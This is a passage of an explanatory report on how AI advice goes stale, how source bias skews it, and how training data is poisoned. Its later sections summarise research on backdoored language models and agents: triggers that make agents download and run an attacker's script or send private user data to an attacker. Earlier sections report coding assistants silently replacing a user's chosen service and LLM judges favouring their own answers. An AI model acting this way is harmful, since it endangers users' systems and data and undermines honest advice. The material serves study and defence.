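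Age may not be the whole cause. The updates in this benchmark are invented and often contradict real knowledge. One early statement correctly attributes *The Marriage of Figaro* to Pierre Beaumarchais, and a later one attributes it to Thomas Kyd. The obsolete statement agreed with what the models had probably learned in training. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest that a test with unfamiliar names could separate the effect of age from the effect of prior knowledge.

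Memories often go stale without any later statement directly contradicting them. A user may say that they cycle to work and, months later, report a broken leg without mentioning cycling. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 scenarios of this general kind. The best existing model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. It did best when the new message concerned the same fact as the old memory, such as where the user lives. It recognised 92% of these memories as outdated when asked directly, but when a request took the old fact for granted, it resisted the false assumption only 30% of the time.

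Retrieving the new information did not solve this problem. When a request assumed the old fact, the memory system LightMem found the new information 77.5% of the time, but still failed 99% of those cases. Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMEM, which decides what a new message invalidates as soon as the message arrives. With the same language model, overall accuracy rose from 8.7% to 68.0%, but it was still below 45% on requests that mentioned neither fact.

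Some of the expected inferences are debatable. In one example, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot in relentless dry heat. The benchmark counts this as evidence that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be travelling.

### When everyone acts on the same delayed report

A report can become misleading within seconds if many consumers act on it. Suppose ten servers share 20 jobs a second, each server can finish 2.5 jobs a second, and a board showing the length of each server's queue refreshes every ten seconds. If only one server is idle at a refresh and every job goes to the server with the shortest reported queue, that server receives all 200 jobs that arrive before the next refresh. It finishes about 25 and has about 175 waiting, while the other nine receive none. An even split would have given each server 20 jobs, which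 it could have finished in that time.

Mitzenmacher, in *How Useful is Old Information?*, calls this herd behaviour. He compares it to a supermarket announcing a new checkout, where the longest queue often soon forms. In his simulations of 100 servers, joining the shortest queue worked best with current information. With even a short delay, it did worse than choosing a server at random, especially under heavy load. Like the navigation service's report of an empty road, this advice is adaptive as well as stale.

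A better rule is to pick two servers at random and use the one with the shorter reported queue. In the example, the idle server is in the pair for one job in five, so it receives about 40 jobs instead of 200. This rule uses the advice but limits its influence. It outperformed random choice over a wide range of delays, and over much of that range it also outperformed the same rule with three servers. Random choice was best only when the information was very old.

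The harm also depends on how many jobs use the same outdated information. When Mitzenmacher gave each job information of a different random age, keeping the average age the same, performance improved dramatically. Jobs that arrived together no longer all went to the same server, and some had almost current information. Another remedy, where there is a central board, is to record each job on it as soon as the job chooses a server. The idle server then appears busier after each arrival, and later jobs go elsewhere.

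### Expiry dates, supersession links and drift alarms

An expiry date works well when somebody knows how long advice will apply, as with a price list or a fixed support period for software. The 50-reversal test suggests that large models can follow such a date reliably. But many reversals are unscheduled. Nobody writing a memo in 2019 could have known when the Supreme Court would overrule *Chevron*. A default expiry period would discard sound advice if it were too short and leave stale advice in use if it were too long.

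A supersession link records that a newer document replaces an older one. People can add it after the change, so they don't have to predict it, but the link helps only if somebody notices the replacement and records it. A simple link also misses other material that depended on the old document. *PACMI* (2026) addresses this for agent memory by storing memories and new evidence in a graph that links those that depend on each other. When one memory becomes invalid, the system can then check the others that relied on it. It would still miss the effect of the broken leg if nothing linked the user's health to the commute. *PACMI* also argues for preserving history, since stale memories are sometimes useful. For example, an assistant that deleted the cycling memory could not say how the user used to travel.

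A drift alarm monitors errors and triggers a refresh when they grow too large. The monitoring can take more time than it saves. Liu and colleagues tested a basic alarm that kept exact counts for 1,500 past query conditions. On the query type in the table above, its better setting took 1,161 seconds in total, including 95 seconds to keep the counts current, compared with 1,093 seconds for never refreshing. SWatcher+ tracked fewer than 50 conditions and spent about 5 seconds keeping its counts current.

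The basic alarm responds to the 90th percentile of the errors so that a few extreme values do not trigger needless retraining, but this means it can miss rare, serious errors. If retraining fails to bring the error below the threshold, the system multiplies the threshold by 1.5, so a persistent fault may eventually stop triggering the alarm. This kind of alarm also works only if the correct answers arrive soon after the advice. A database can count the records once a query has run, but a law firm may not learn that its assistant relied on an outdated rule until a case goes badly. A rise in error also does not identify its cause, which may be the system's own actions.

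## How does the source of advice bias it?

Updating advice removes errors caused by outdated information, but not a bias that the source adds to every answer. If a company sells an image-resizing service, its adviser can still favour that service even if the company retrains it every night. Asking more advisers doesn't help either if they all share the same bias.

### Bias and noise

Suppose several advisers estimate how many servers a website will need. Their estimates are too high by *b* on average, which is the bias, and scatter around that average with standard deviation σ, which is the noise. If *n* advisers share the bias but their noise is independent, the expected squared error of their average is

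$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

For *b* = 2 and σ = 6, this is 4 + 36 = 40 with one adviser and 4 + 4 = 8 with nine. It never falls below 4, however many advisers the consumer adds. Adding advisers makes their average steadier, which can make it look more trustworthy than it is.

In practice the noise isn't independent either. If the random errors of each pair of advisers have correlation ρ, the second term becomes σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*), which cannot fall below ρσ². *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. At that value, averaging three equally noisy models removes about 15% of the noise variance, compared with 67% for three independent advisers. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This comparison is rough because the human figures come from other work. Some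 correlation is also inevitable when nobody could have foreseen an event.

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes on multiple-choice tests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, against 33% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did pairs of accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company. Replacing two weak advisers with two strong ones therefore reduces the number of errors but makes the remaining ones harder to catch by comparing their answers.

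A majority vote can be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 advisers were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

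Source bias leans in a consistent direction over many questions. A misconception that advisers share about one point of law need not favour anyone, and the next may lean the other way, so it is not source bias. But on any single question it has the same effect, because a second opinion repeats the mistake.

### Interest, habit and sample

Advice can be consistently biased because someone gains from the error. *Strategyproof Learning with Advice* (Balkanski and Zhu, 2024) gives the example of large retailers such as Zara, where store managers predict demand and a central warehouse decides what to ship. Managers gain from higher sales in their own stores, so they have a reason to ask for too much, and there is evidence that they have manipulated their reports when a popular item was scarce.

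A model can also have a bias that benefits nobody in particular, such as a preference for text that resembles its own. Or the adviser may have learned from a skewed sample. If most public code examples call one company's speech-recognition service, a model trained on them will tend to suggest that service even if the model's maker has no stake in it.

The origin of a bias affects what happens after the consumer discovers it. Bias from a habit or a skewed sample stays roughly the same until somebody retrains the model, so the consumer can measure and correct for it. An interested party, however, has a reason to bias its advice further once the consumer starts to discount it.

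### An adviser with a known interest

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an informed adviser can convey when the consumer knows its bias. Suppose a cloud company's adviser knows how much capacity a customer needs, θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the largest need any customer has. The customer buys an amount *a* and loses (*a* − θ)². The adviser wants the customer to buy *b* more than it needs, so the adviser loses (*a* − θ − *b*)². Sending a message adds nothing to the adviser's loss, and the customer cannot check whether the message is true.

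With *b* = 0.1, the adviser cannot credibly report an exact figure. If the customer believed every figure, the adviser would add 0.1. If the customer subtracted 0.1, the adviser would add another 0.1, and so on. A coarser message can survive. Suppose the adviser says "low" when the need is below a cut *t* and "high" when it is above. A customer who hears "low" buys the average of that range, *t*/2, and one who hears "high" buys (1 + *t*)/2. For the adviser to keep to the cut, it must be indifferent between the two replies when the need is exactly *t*. Its preferred purchase, *t* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between them:

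$$t + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t}{2} + \frac{1+t}{2}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{1}{2} - 2b$$

For *b* = 0.1, the cut is at 0.3 and the replies are 0.15 and 0.65. At a need of 0.3, the adviser would like the customer to buy 0.4, which is 0.25 from either reply. The adviser prefers the low reply when the need is below the cut and the high reply when it is above, so it has no reason to lie.

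A third message isn't possible. The same indifference condition makes each range longer than the one below it by 4*b*, or 0.4. Three ranges would have lengths *x*, *x* + 0.4 and *x* + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 even when *x* is zero. As *b* grows, the cut moves down and reaches zero at *b* = 1/4. The adviser then says "high" whatever the need, so the customer learns nothing and buys 0.5. With *b* = 0.1, two messages reduce the customer's average squared error from 0.083 without advice to 0.031.

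Several of Crawford and Sobel's assumptions fail for a language model. Their adviser knows the truth, but a language model may not. Their consumer knows the size of the bias, but the user of a language model usually doesn't, and the bias may differ from topic to topic. Most importantly, their adviser anticipates how much the consumer will discount its message and chooses the message accordingly. A language model with fixed weights doesn't adjust its bias when one user starts subtracting 0.1, unless the prompt or its training leads it to. The company behind it can adjust the bias by retraining, so the company fits the role of adviser better than the language model does. Users can also put the same question to a language model a thousand times with small changes, an advantage that the 1982 model rules out.

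### Paid recommendations and close calls

A sponsor's payment can give a shopping assistant an interest in recommending the sponsored product over a rival. Let *d* be the sponsored product's value to the user minus the rival's, and suppose *d* is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. If the assistant treats the payment as worth 0.2 on the same scale, it recommends the sponsored product whenever *d* is above −0.2, which is 60% of the time instead of 50% without the payment.

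The sponsor gets a fifth more recommendations, and one recommendation in ten is wrong. The user loses only 0.1 on average in those cases, because the payment changes the choice only when the products are nearly equal. A reviewer who reads the answers one at a time may find each one defensible. A better test would repeat the questions with a different sponsor, or none, and count how many recommendations change.

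### Favoured providers in generated code

Coding assistants favour some companies' services even when nobody has told them to. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) opens with an incident in which one of the researchers asked Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash to fix code that used Dragonfly, an open-source speech-recognition tool. The model rewrote the code to use Google Speech Recognition, a paid service. GPT-3.5-Turbo fixed the same code and kept Dragonfly.

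The researchers then tested seven models from 2024 with 17,014 prompts covering 30 kinds of application. When the models wrote code from scratch, the median Gini index was 0.80. This index is 0 if a model uses all providers equally often and approaches 1 if it always uses the same one. For speech recognition, more than 78% of the programs used Google's services. When the prompt already contained code, the models replaced the user's chosen service in 2% of 571,057 responses.

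A high Gini index doesn't prove that the advice was bad, because the favoured service may be the best one. The replacements are stronger evidence, since the user had already chosen a service and hadn't asked for another. Although 2% is a low rate, 87% of the participants in a small human study accepted the code without noticing the change.

It is unclear where these preferences come from. Gemini favoured Google, its maker, in 8 of the 15 applications that Google, Amazon and Microsoft all support, which would fit a commercial interest. But Meta's Llama-3.1-405B also preferred Google to Amazon, and none of the seven models tended to switch users to Microsoft, although Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, which made two of them. Market share doesn't explain the pattern either. A report cited by Zhang and colleagues gives Microsoft's Azure 23% of the cloud market, but only 2% of the cloud-hosting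 programs used it. Zhang and colleagues had no access to the training data, so they could not tell whether the companies had shaped the preferences deliberately.

### Search models that prefer machine-written text

In 2023 Dai and co-authors reported that neural search models tend to rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. They called this "source bias", a term this report uses more broadly. These models turn questions and passages into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and rank passages by how well the numbers match. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that older methods that count matching words show no such consistent preference.

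Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the result but disputed that it is inherent in neural search. All the models in their replication had been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions with passages that people had marked as relevant. Xion and Nejdl therefore tested the search model Contriever before and after that training, on a store that held each scientific abstract in both its original form and a Llama 2 rewrite. Before the training, Contriever put the correct original first for 27.7% of the queries and its rewritten version first for 22.7%. After the training, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%.

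Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, which tested 13 search models on 14 datasets. The five models trained mainly on human relevance labels all leaned towards machine-written text on all 14 datasets, though some of the differences could be due to chance. The other eight models had no shared preference.

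The researchers propose that relevance labels lead search models to favour machine-written text. In MS MARCO, passages that people had marked as relevant were more predictable to a language model, and used slightly more specific words, than the rest of the collection. Machine-written passages differ from human-written ones in the same two ways, so a search model that learns to reward these features will also reward machine-written text, even though nobody labelled any passage by its author.

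Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to predictability. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) argues that search models overrate text with low perplexity, which is text that a language model can easily predict. Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the search models' own internal representations and found that it agreed with relevance barely more often than chance. In Huang and colleagues' study, perplexity correlated only very weakly with the five models' scores (between −0.02 and −0.03), so it is at most one of several features involved.

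Training on MS MARCO can increase or reduce a search model's preference for machine-written text. Before this training, some models had a strong preference on certain datasets, which the training reduced. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, Contriever went from a clear preference to almost none. The training seems to pull models towards a mild preference, whether they started with a stronger or a weaker one.

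In these experiments the preference is nearly harmless, since both versions of a passage have the same meaning. It becomes dangerous when a fluent machine-written page contains an error that the human-written page doesn't. It also helps anyone who plants machine-written material in a store.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

Developers often use one language model to grade the answers of others. The grades serve as advice to whoever chooses a model, but the judge may favour its own answers. Counting how often a judge picks its own answers can't show this bias, because a good model's answers should often win. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, therefore compared how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions that practising doctors had asked, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model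 wrote them. If a model ranks its own answer third and the other seven rank it fifth on average, its self-preference is two positions.

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also ranked its answers first overall, and its gap was only 0.97. The two Qwen models seldom ranked their own answers near the top, but still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

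This design removes differences in answer quality, but the judges may still differ in which facts they get wrong. A model that writes the wrong drug dose in an answer may approve the same dose as a judge. That would be a correlated error rather than a preference for familiar style. The physician review was still incomplete, so the results don't show whether a model or its seven rivals ranked its answers more accurately.

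In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the test. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and the same models scored these selections without knowing which model had made them. The selections were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model half the time, against 10% by chance. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average. The overall preference was close to zero after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. An analysis that kept all ten judges also found no significant self-preference.

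The two studies are compatible if self-preference depends largely on an answer's wording or factual content, because a list of story elements contains neither the model's phrasing nor its claims about the world. Familiar wording probably doesn't fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs that were equally predictable to the judge and still found self-preference on a coding test, although the preference nearly disappeared on a medical test.

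### Disclosure and blind comparison

A bias can be disclosed only if someone has measured it, and disclosure helps when the adviser doesn't react to it. If an estimator always adds 2 servers, a consumer who knows this can subtract 2. Disclosure can backfire when the adviser is strategic, as Crawford and Sobel's model shows. With *b* = 0.1, a customer who doesn't know about the bias follows the adviser's exact figure, buys 0.1 too much and has a squared error of 0.01. A customer who knows gets only "low" or "high", and the average squared error is 0.031. In this example disclosure helps only when *b* is above about 0.29, where believing the adviser is worse than having no advice.

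Blind comparison hides who produced each option, which prevents judges from favoring an option because of its label. Chae and colleagues found that judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when told it was "your own" than when told the same selection came from another language model. The actual source made no significant difference. But blinding can't remove a bias that responds to the content. Ansari and colleagues found that hiding names did not reduce self-preference, perhaps because a model doesn't always treat its product name as referring to itself. On the same 200 questions, self-preference was 1.24 positions with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown.

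Asking for fairness can also fail. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a smaller set of prompts, about half of them chosen because they had led models to replace the user's service. Across the seven models, the average replacement rate was about 30% with the original prompts and 44% when the prompt asked for a fair and objective answer. Telling the model to use the named service reduced the rate to 10%, but that only helps users who already know which service they want, not those asking for a recommendation.

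### Opposed advisers and correction from outcomes

The biases of two advisers can cancel out if they are opposite. If one estimate is 2 too high and another 2 too low on average, their mean is unbiased. However, the consumer needs to know that the biases are opposite and about equal, and strategic advisers may both exaggerate. Advisers from rival companies don't necessarily have opposite biases. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, including those from other companies, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when the judge makes the same mistake. The effect was larger for models from the judge's own company. A panel drawn from several companies should therefore reduce self-preference but not the errors that come from shared mistakes.

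When advisers have a stake in the decision, the consumer can sometimes remove the gain from exaggerating. Suppose five store managers want the warehouse to set one common stock level, and their preferred levels are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. If the warehouse uses the average, the manager who wants 40 can report 1,000 and raise the level from 30 to 222. If it uses the median, the same report leaves the level at 30.

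Balkanski and Zhu build on this idea by adding copies of the warehouse's own estimate to the managers' reports before taking the median. No manager can gain by lying. A setting γ between 0 and 2 controls how many copies the warehouse adds, with lower values giving its estimate more weight. The total error is at most (1 + γ) times the minimum if the warehouse's estimate is perfect, and at most (1 + 4/γ) times the minimum however bad it is. For γ = 1, these limits are 2 and 5. The guarantee assumes that each manager wants the common level to be close to their own figure, which isn't true of a manager who always wants more stock. The approach also doesn't extend to choosing among three or more ways of labelling the data. Balkanski and Zhu prove that, for this task, any deterministic rule of this kind that makes good use of a correct estimate has no limit on the damage from a wrong one.

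The most direct remedy is to estimate the bias from past outcomes and subtract it. The average error over *m* past estimates with known outcomes is an estimate of *b* with variance σ²/*m*. Subtracting it replaces *b*² in the expected squared error with σ²/*m*. For *b* = 2 and σ = 6, a correction based on fewer than nine outcomes increases the expected squared error. With 36 outcomes, the expected squared error for one adviser falls from 40 to 37. The gain is small because most of the error is noise, but the correction would matter more to a consumer who averages many estimates.

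Huang and colleagues applied a similar correction to search models, using pairs of passages instead of outcomes. They averaged the difference between the embeddings of machine-written and human-written versions, and removed that component from every passage's embedding. On five datasets, this left between 10% and 67% of the original preference, depending on the search model. They also reduced the preference by training on irrelevant examples that were closer in style to the relevant ones, but the resulting search models were less accurate.

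Using outcomes to correct for bias fails when the consumer sees only the results of the advice it followed. A team that installs the recommended package learns how well that package works, but not whether another would have worked better. The correction also fails when the bias differs between topics, because opposite biases can cancel out in the overall average. And if an adviser with a stake in the decision learns that the consumer subtracts 2, the adviser can start adding 4.

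## How is an adviser poisoned during training?

Past outcomes can reveal a steady bias, but an attacker who corrupts the training data can choose where the errors fall. If the errors are rare enough, an average over past outcomes will not reveal them.

### General damage, chosen questions and hidden triggers

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) divides poisoning attacks by their goal. Untargeted poisoning makes a model worse in general. Targeted poisoning makes it wrong on particular inputs without changing its other answers. A *backdoor* makes it misbehave whenever its input contains a trigger, such as a phrase that the attacker chose. A poisoned package adviser could therefore give poor recommendations on every topic, recommend a malicious package only when asked for one that resizes images, or recommend it only when the request mentions a certain folder.

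Ordinary accuracy tests can detect the first kind but usually miss the other two. Suppose an adviser answers 9,000 of 10,000 test questions correctly, and three of those 9,000 are about resizing images. If a targeted attack makes all three answers wrong, accuracy falls from 90.00% to 89.97%, a change that retraining could cause by chance. A backdoor doesn't lower accuracy unless a test question contains the trigger, and adding more ordinary questions won't help, because only the attacker knows the trigger. The flip rate also usually misses targeted attacks and backdoors.

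General damage follows a pattern that researchers can measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with different shares of corrupted material and compared each with a matching clean model. They measured perplexity on clean text, where higher perplexity means worse predictions. If ε is the poisoned share, the relative increase in perplexity was roughly

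$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

They prove that if the training objective changes smoothly with ε, the exponent *a* should generally be 2, so halving the poisoned share would cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers and changed with model size and during training. Whatever the exponent, the damage depends on the poisoned *share*, so an attacker needs more corrupted text as the training set grows, though some backdoors don't follow this rule.

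### Four keys that spoil a learned index

A learned index shows how general damage arises. Suppose a database holds ten records with keys 10, 20, 30, ..., 100. Their ranks, or positions in sorted order, are 1 to 10. The line *rank = key/10* fits them exactly, so the index finds every record on the first attempt.

An attacker then inserts the keys 91, 92, 93 and 94, and the operator rebuilds the index. The best line by least squares through the 14 points is approximately *rank = 0.131 × key − 1.12*. For the original keys, it gives these results:

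| Key | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 14 |
| Predicted rank | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 8.1 | 9.4 | 10.7 | 12.0 |
| Error | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | −2.0 |

The predictions for 90 and 100, rounded to whole positions, are each off by two. An index with a fixed search window must therefore cover five positions on every lookup, which takes up to three comparisons instead of one.

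Only one of the original records, key 100, has moved, from 10th place to 14th. The old line would have missed it by four places but still found the other nine at once. Refitting the line reduces the error on key 100 but introduces errors on other keys, so six of the ten original keys are now at least one place off after rounding.

A key's rank is the number of keys up to and including it, so each inserted key adds one to the rank of every key above it. Inserting 91 changes only the rank of key 100, whereas inserting 11 would change the ranks of nine keys. Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia (2020), in *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data*, point out that these shifts don't occur in ordinary attacks on regression, where the attacker chooses both coordinates of a false point and the honest points stay where they were. In an index, the attacker chooses only the key, and the other keys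 determine its rank.

### From larger errors to slower lookups

Kornaropoulos and colleagues carried out the first study of such attacks. Their attacker knows every legitimate key and can add up to 20% more before the operator builds the index. Poisoning a single line increased its mean squared error by up to 100 times. For a two-stage index, in which one model passes each query to one of many small linear models, the paper's list of results gives an increase of up to 300 times for the whole index and 3,000 times for one of the small models. (The abstract gives 3,000 for both.)

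These figures describe errors, not delays, because the fast code behind the original learned index was not public. The delays should be much smaller, since a 100-fold increase in squared error means a typical guess is about ten times further off, which adds only three or four steps to a binary search.

The 2020 attack adds keys one at a time, each where it increases the error most. In *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026), Sato, Aumüller and Matsui proved that this gives the best attack with a single key, which is always directly next to an existing key. With several keys, the method can miss the best attack. For the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, it adds 12 and then 10, but adding 37 and 38 increases the error more. Over 3,000 test cases, it still achieved at least 93% of the largest possible error. The best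 poison keys are always next to legitimate keys or each other, as 91 to 94 are in the earlier example, so an outlier filter won't remove them.

Later tests by Jue (2026), in *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*, measured lookup times in ALEX, a learned index that leaves gaps between records for new ones and expands or splits a section that fills up. Adding 5% to 20% more keys before the index was built had almost no effect, but inserting keys in batches while it was running made lookups of the original keys up to 2.8 times slower. Jue attributes the slowdown to repeated reorganisation of the index rather than to errors in its model.

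By the end of the test, randomly chosen keys often did as much damage as keys chosen with full knowledge of the index, so some of the slowdown might also occur when a database grows quickly without an attacker. Jue similarly suggests that the results of earlier studies may partly reflect sensitivity to unusual data. The test did not compare the running index with a conventional B-tree, so it is unclear how much of the slowdown is specific to learned indexes.

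The PGM-index is a learned index that uses several straight segments instead of one line. It uses as few segments as it can while keeping every prediction within ε positions of the true one (ε no longer means the poisoned share). With ε = 1, one segment is enough for the ten original keys in the example, but the 14 keys need two. In *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* (2026), Sato, Aumüller and Matsui planted 10% more keys to force the index to use as many segments as possible. The table shows their results on six real datasets with ε = 128, and Jue's results for ALEX. A value of 1 means no change.

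| Index | Planted keys | Size | Lookup time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALEX | 5–20%, before the build | Not reported | At most 1.03× |
| ALEX | In batches, while running | Not reported | Up to 2.8× |
| PGM-index | 10%, before the build | 1.46–120× | 1.01–1.22× |
| Two-stage learned index | 10%, before the build | 1× | 1.00–1.33× |
| B+-tree (conventional) | 10%, before the build | 1.1× | 0.99–1.01× |

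The error bound holds whatever keys the attacker plants. With ε = 128, the last step of a lookup still covers about 257 positions, which takes at most nine comparisons. The index needs extra memory to maintain this bound, whereas the two-stage index stays the same size but takes longer to search. The 120-fold growth was from about 0.01 MB to 1.2 MB on one dataset, still far less than the B+-tree's 15.6 MB. On a dataset from Amazon, the attack eliminated the PGM-index's speed advantage. Lookups took about 0.80 microseconds in the clean PGM-index and 0.96 in the B+-tree, but about 0.95 in both after the attack.

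Raising ε makes a clean index smaller but more vulnerable. On the worst-affected dataset, the same share of planted keys multiplied the number of segments by 12 with ε = 16 and by 120 with ε = 128. These attacks assume the attacker knows every key, and generating the planted keys took between 1 and 15 hours. Sato and colleagues also computed an upper bound on the number of segments any attack could produce, which was at most 1.92 times the number their own attack produced. An operator could use this bound to set aside enough memory in advance.

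Researchers have also attacked learned cardinality estimators and learned index advisors, which recommend the indexes a database should build. Both learn from stored data or past queries, so anyone who can submit records or queries may be able to influence them. Poisoning them can do more harm than poisoning a learned index, because no local search corrects a bad query plan, and a badly chosen index may stay in place for months.

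### How many documents poison a language model?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported the largest experiment on poisoning during training up to that time. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added training documents in which a trigger was followed by gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

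With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every model size tested, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered much more than their share of the text. One likely reason is that the trigger rarely appears in clean text, so more clean text does little to change what the model has learned about it. Larger models also learn more from each example.

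The result also held in a later stage of training. When the researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The experiment leaves several questions open. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more useful attack might need more documents. The researchers did not give the pretrained models the realistic further training used to make an assistant. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers also added the poisoned documents themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an outsider could get 250 documents into a company's training data.

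In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied whether an attacker could get text into training data through comments on web pages. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in stored copies of pages and ran the copies through the usual processing. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages where the comment survived passed the filters. At these rates, about 0.13% of randomly chosen pages would carry a planted comment into the training data, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 in.

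That estimate combines two different kinds of poison. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the 2025 experiment averaged 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words). Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. So a false claim in ordinary prose is more likely to survive rewriting than gibberish, the kind of poison for which 250 documents are known to be enough.

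Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. This is targeted poisoning, which needs no trigger and affects only one topic. The models came to prefer the favoured company, but instruction training on clean data removed much of the effect. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

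### From planted text to harmful actions

Backdoors can survive further training better than preferences do. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's script whenever a request included a file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path can occur in ordinary work, so the attacker doesn't have to plant anything when the agent is in use.

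The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts per request and counted an attack as successful if at least one attempt produced the malicious command. The attack succeeded on 13.1% of requests for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 51.9% for the 1.7-billion model and 92.7% for the 4-billion model. The rate for a single attempt would be lower. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, even the largest model produced the command for only 10.5% of requests.

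The poisoned models passed ordinary tests. On clean command-line tasks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models chose the right first word of the command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for an unpoisoned model, and never produced the malicious command. The most effective poison was ordinary prose that described the harmful command as standard practice. Poisoning with sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour worked on only 3.2% of requests, so a filter for suspicious conversations would miss the stronger attack.

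Larger models were more vulnerable in this study but less vulnerable in Graf and colleagues' study. One test measured actions and the other measured preferences, which may explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that clean training often covers how a model talks about companies but rarely includes the trigger, so it doesn't correct the backdoor. Neither study tested this second explanation.

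Hu and colleagues used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents in their main experiments, so their results also don't show that a few hundred would be enough to make an agent dangerous. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command for 1.4% of requests. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison produced the command for only 0.8%, so the difference is probably noise.

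### Three routes through an agent's supply chain

Many developers build an agent by taking an existing model and training it on recorded demonstrations of the task. An attacker can plant a backdoor by corrupting the demonstrations, the existing model, or the websites and tools used to produce the demonstrations. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested all three routes on agents that used customer-service tools and agents that browsed the web. In each case, the backdoor made the agent send private user information to the attacker. The table shows how often this happened when the backdoor's trigger was present.

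| What the attacker corrupts | Tool-using agent | Web agent |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrations | 97.1% with 100 poisoned samples | 99.1% with 454 |
| The base model, before clean training | More than 90% | 100% |
| The websites or tools used to collect demonstrations | 100% with 200 poisoned samples | 91.7% with 1,242 |

The first route needed few poisoned samples, but the success rate on the tool-using agent jumped from about 1% with 80 samples to 97.1% with 100. The second result comes from an extreme case, in which the attacker had poisoned a quarter or half of the base model's training samples. A base model trained on a smaller share of poisoned samples might lose its backdoor more easily.

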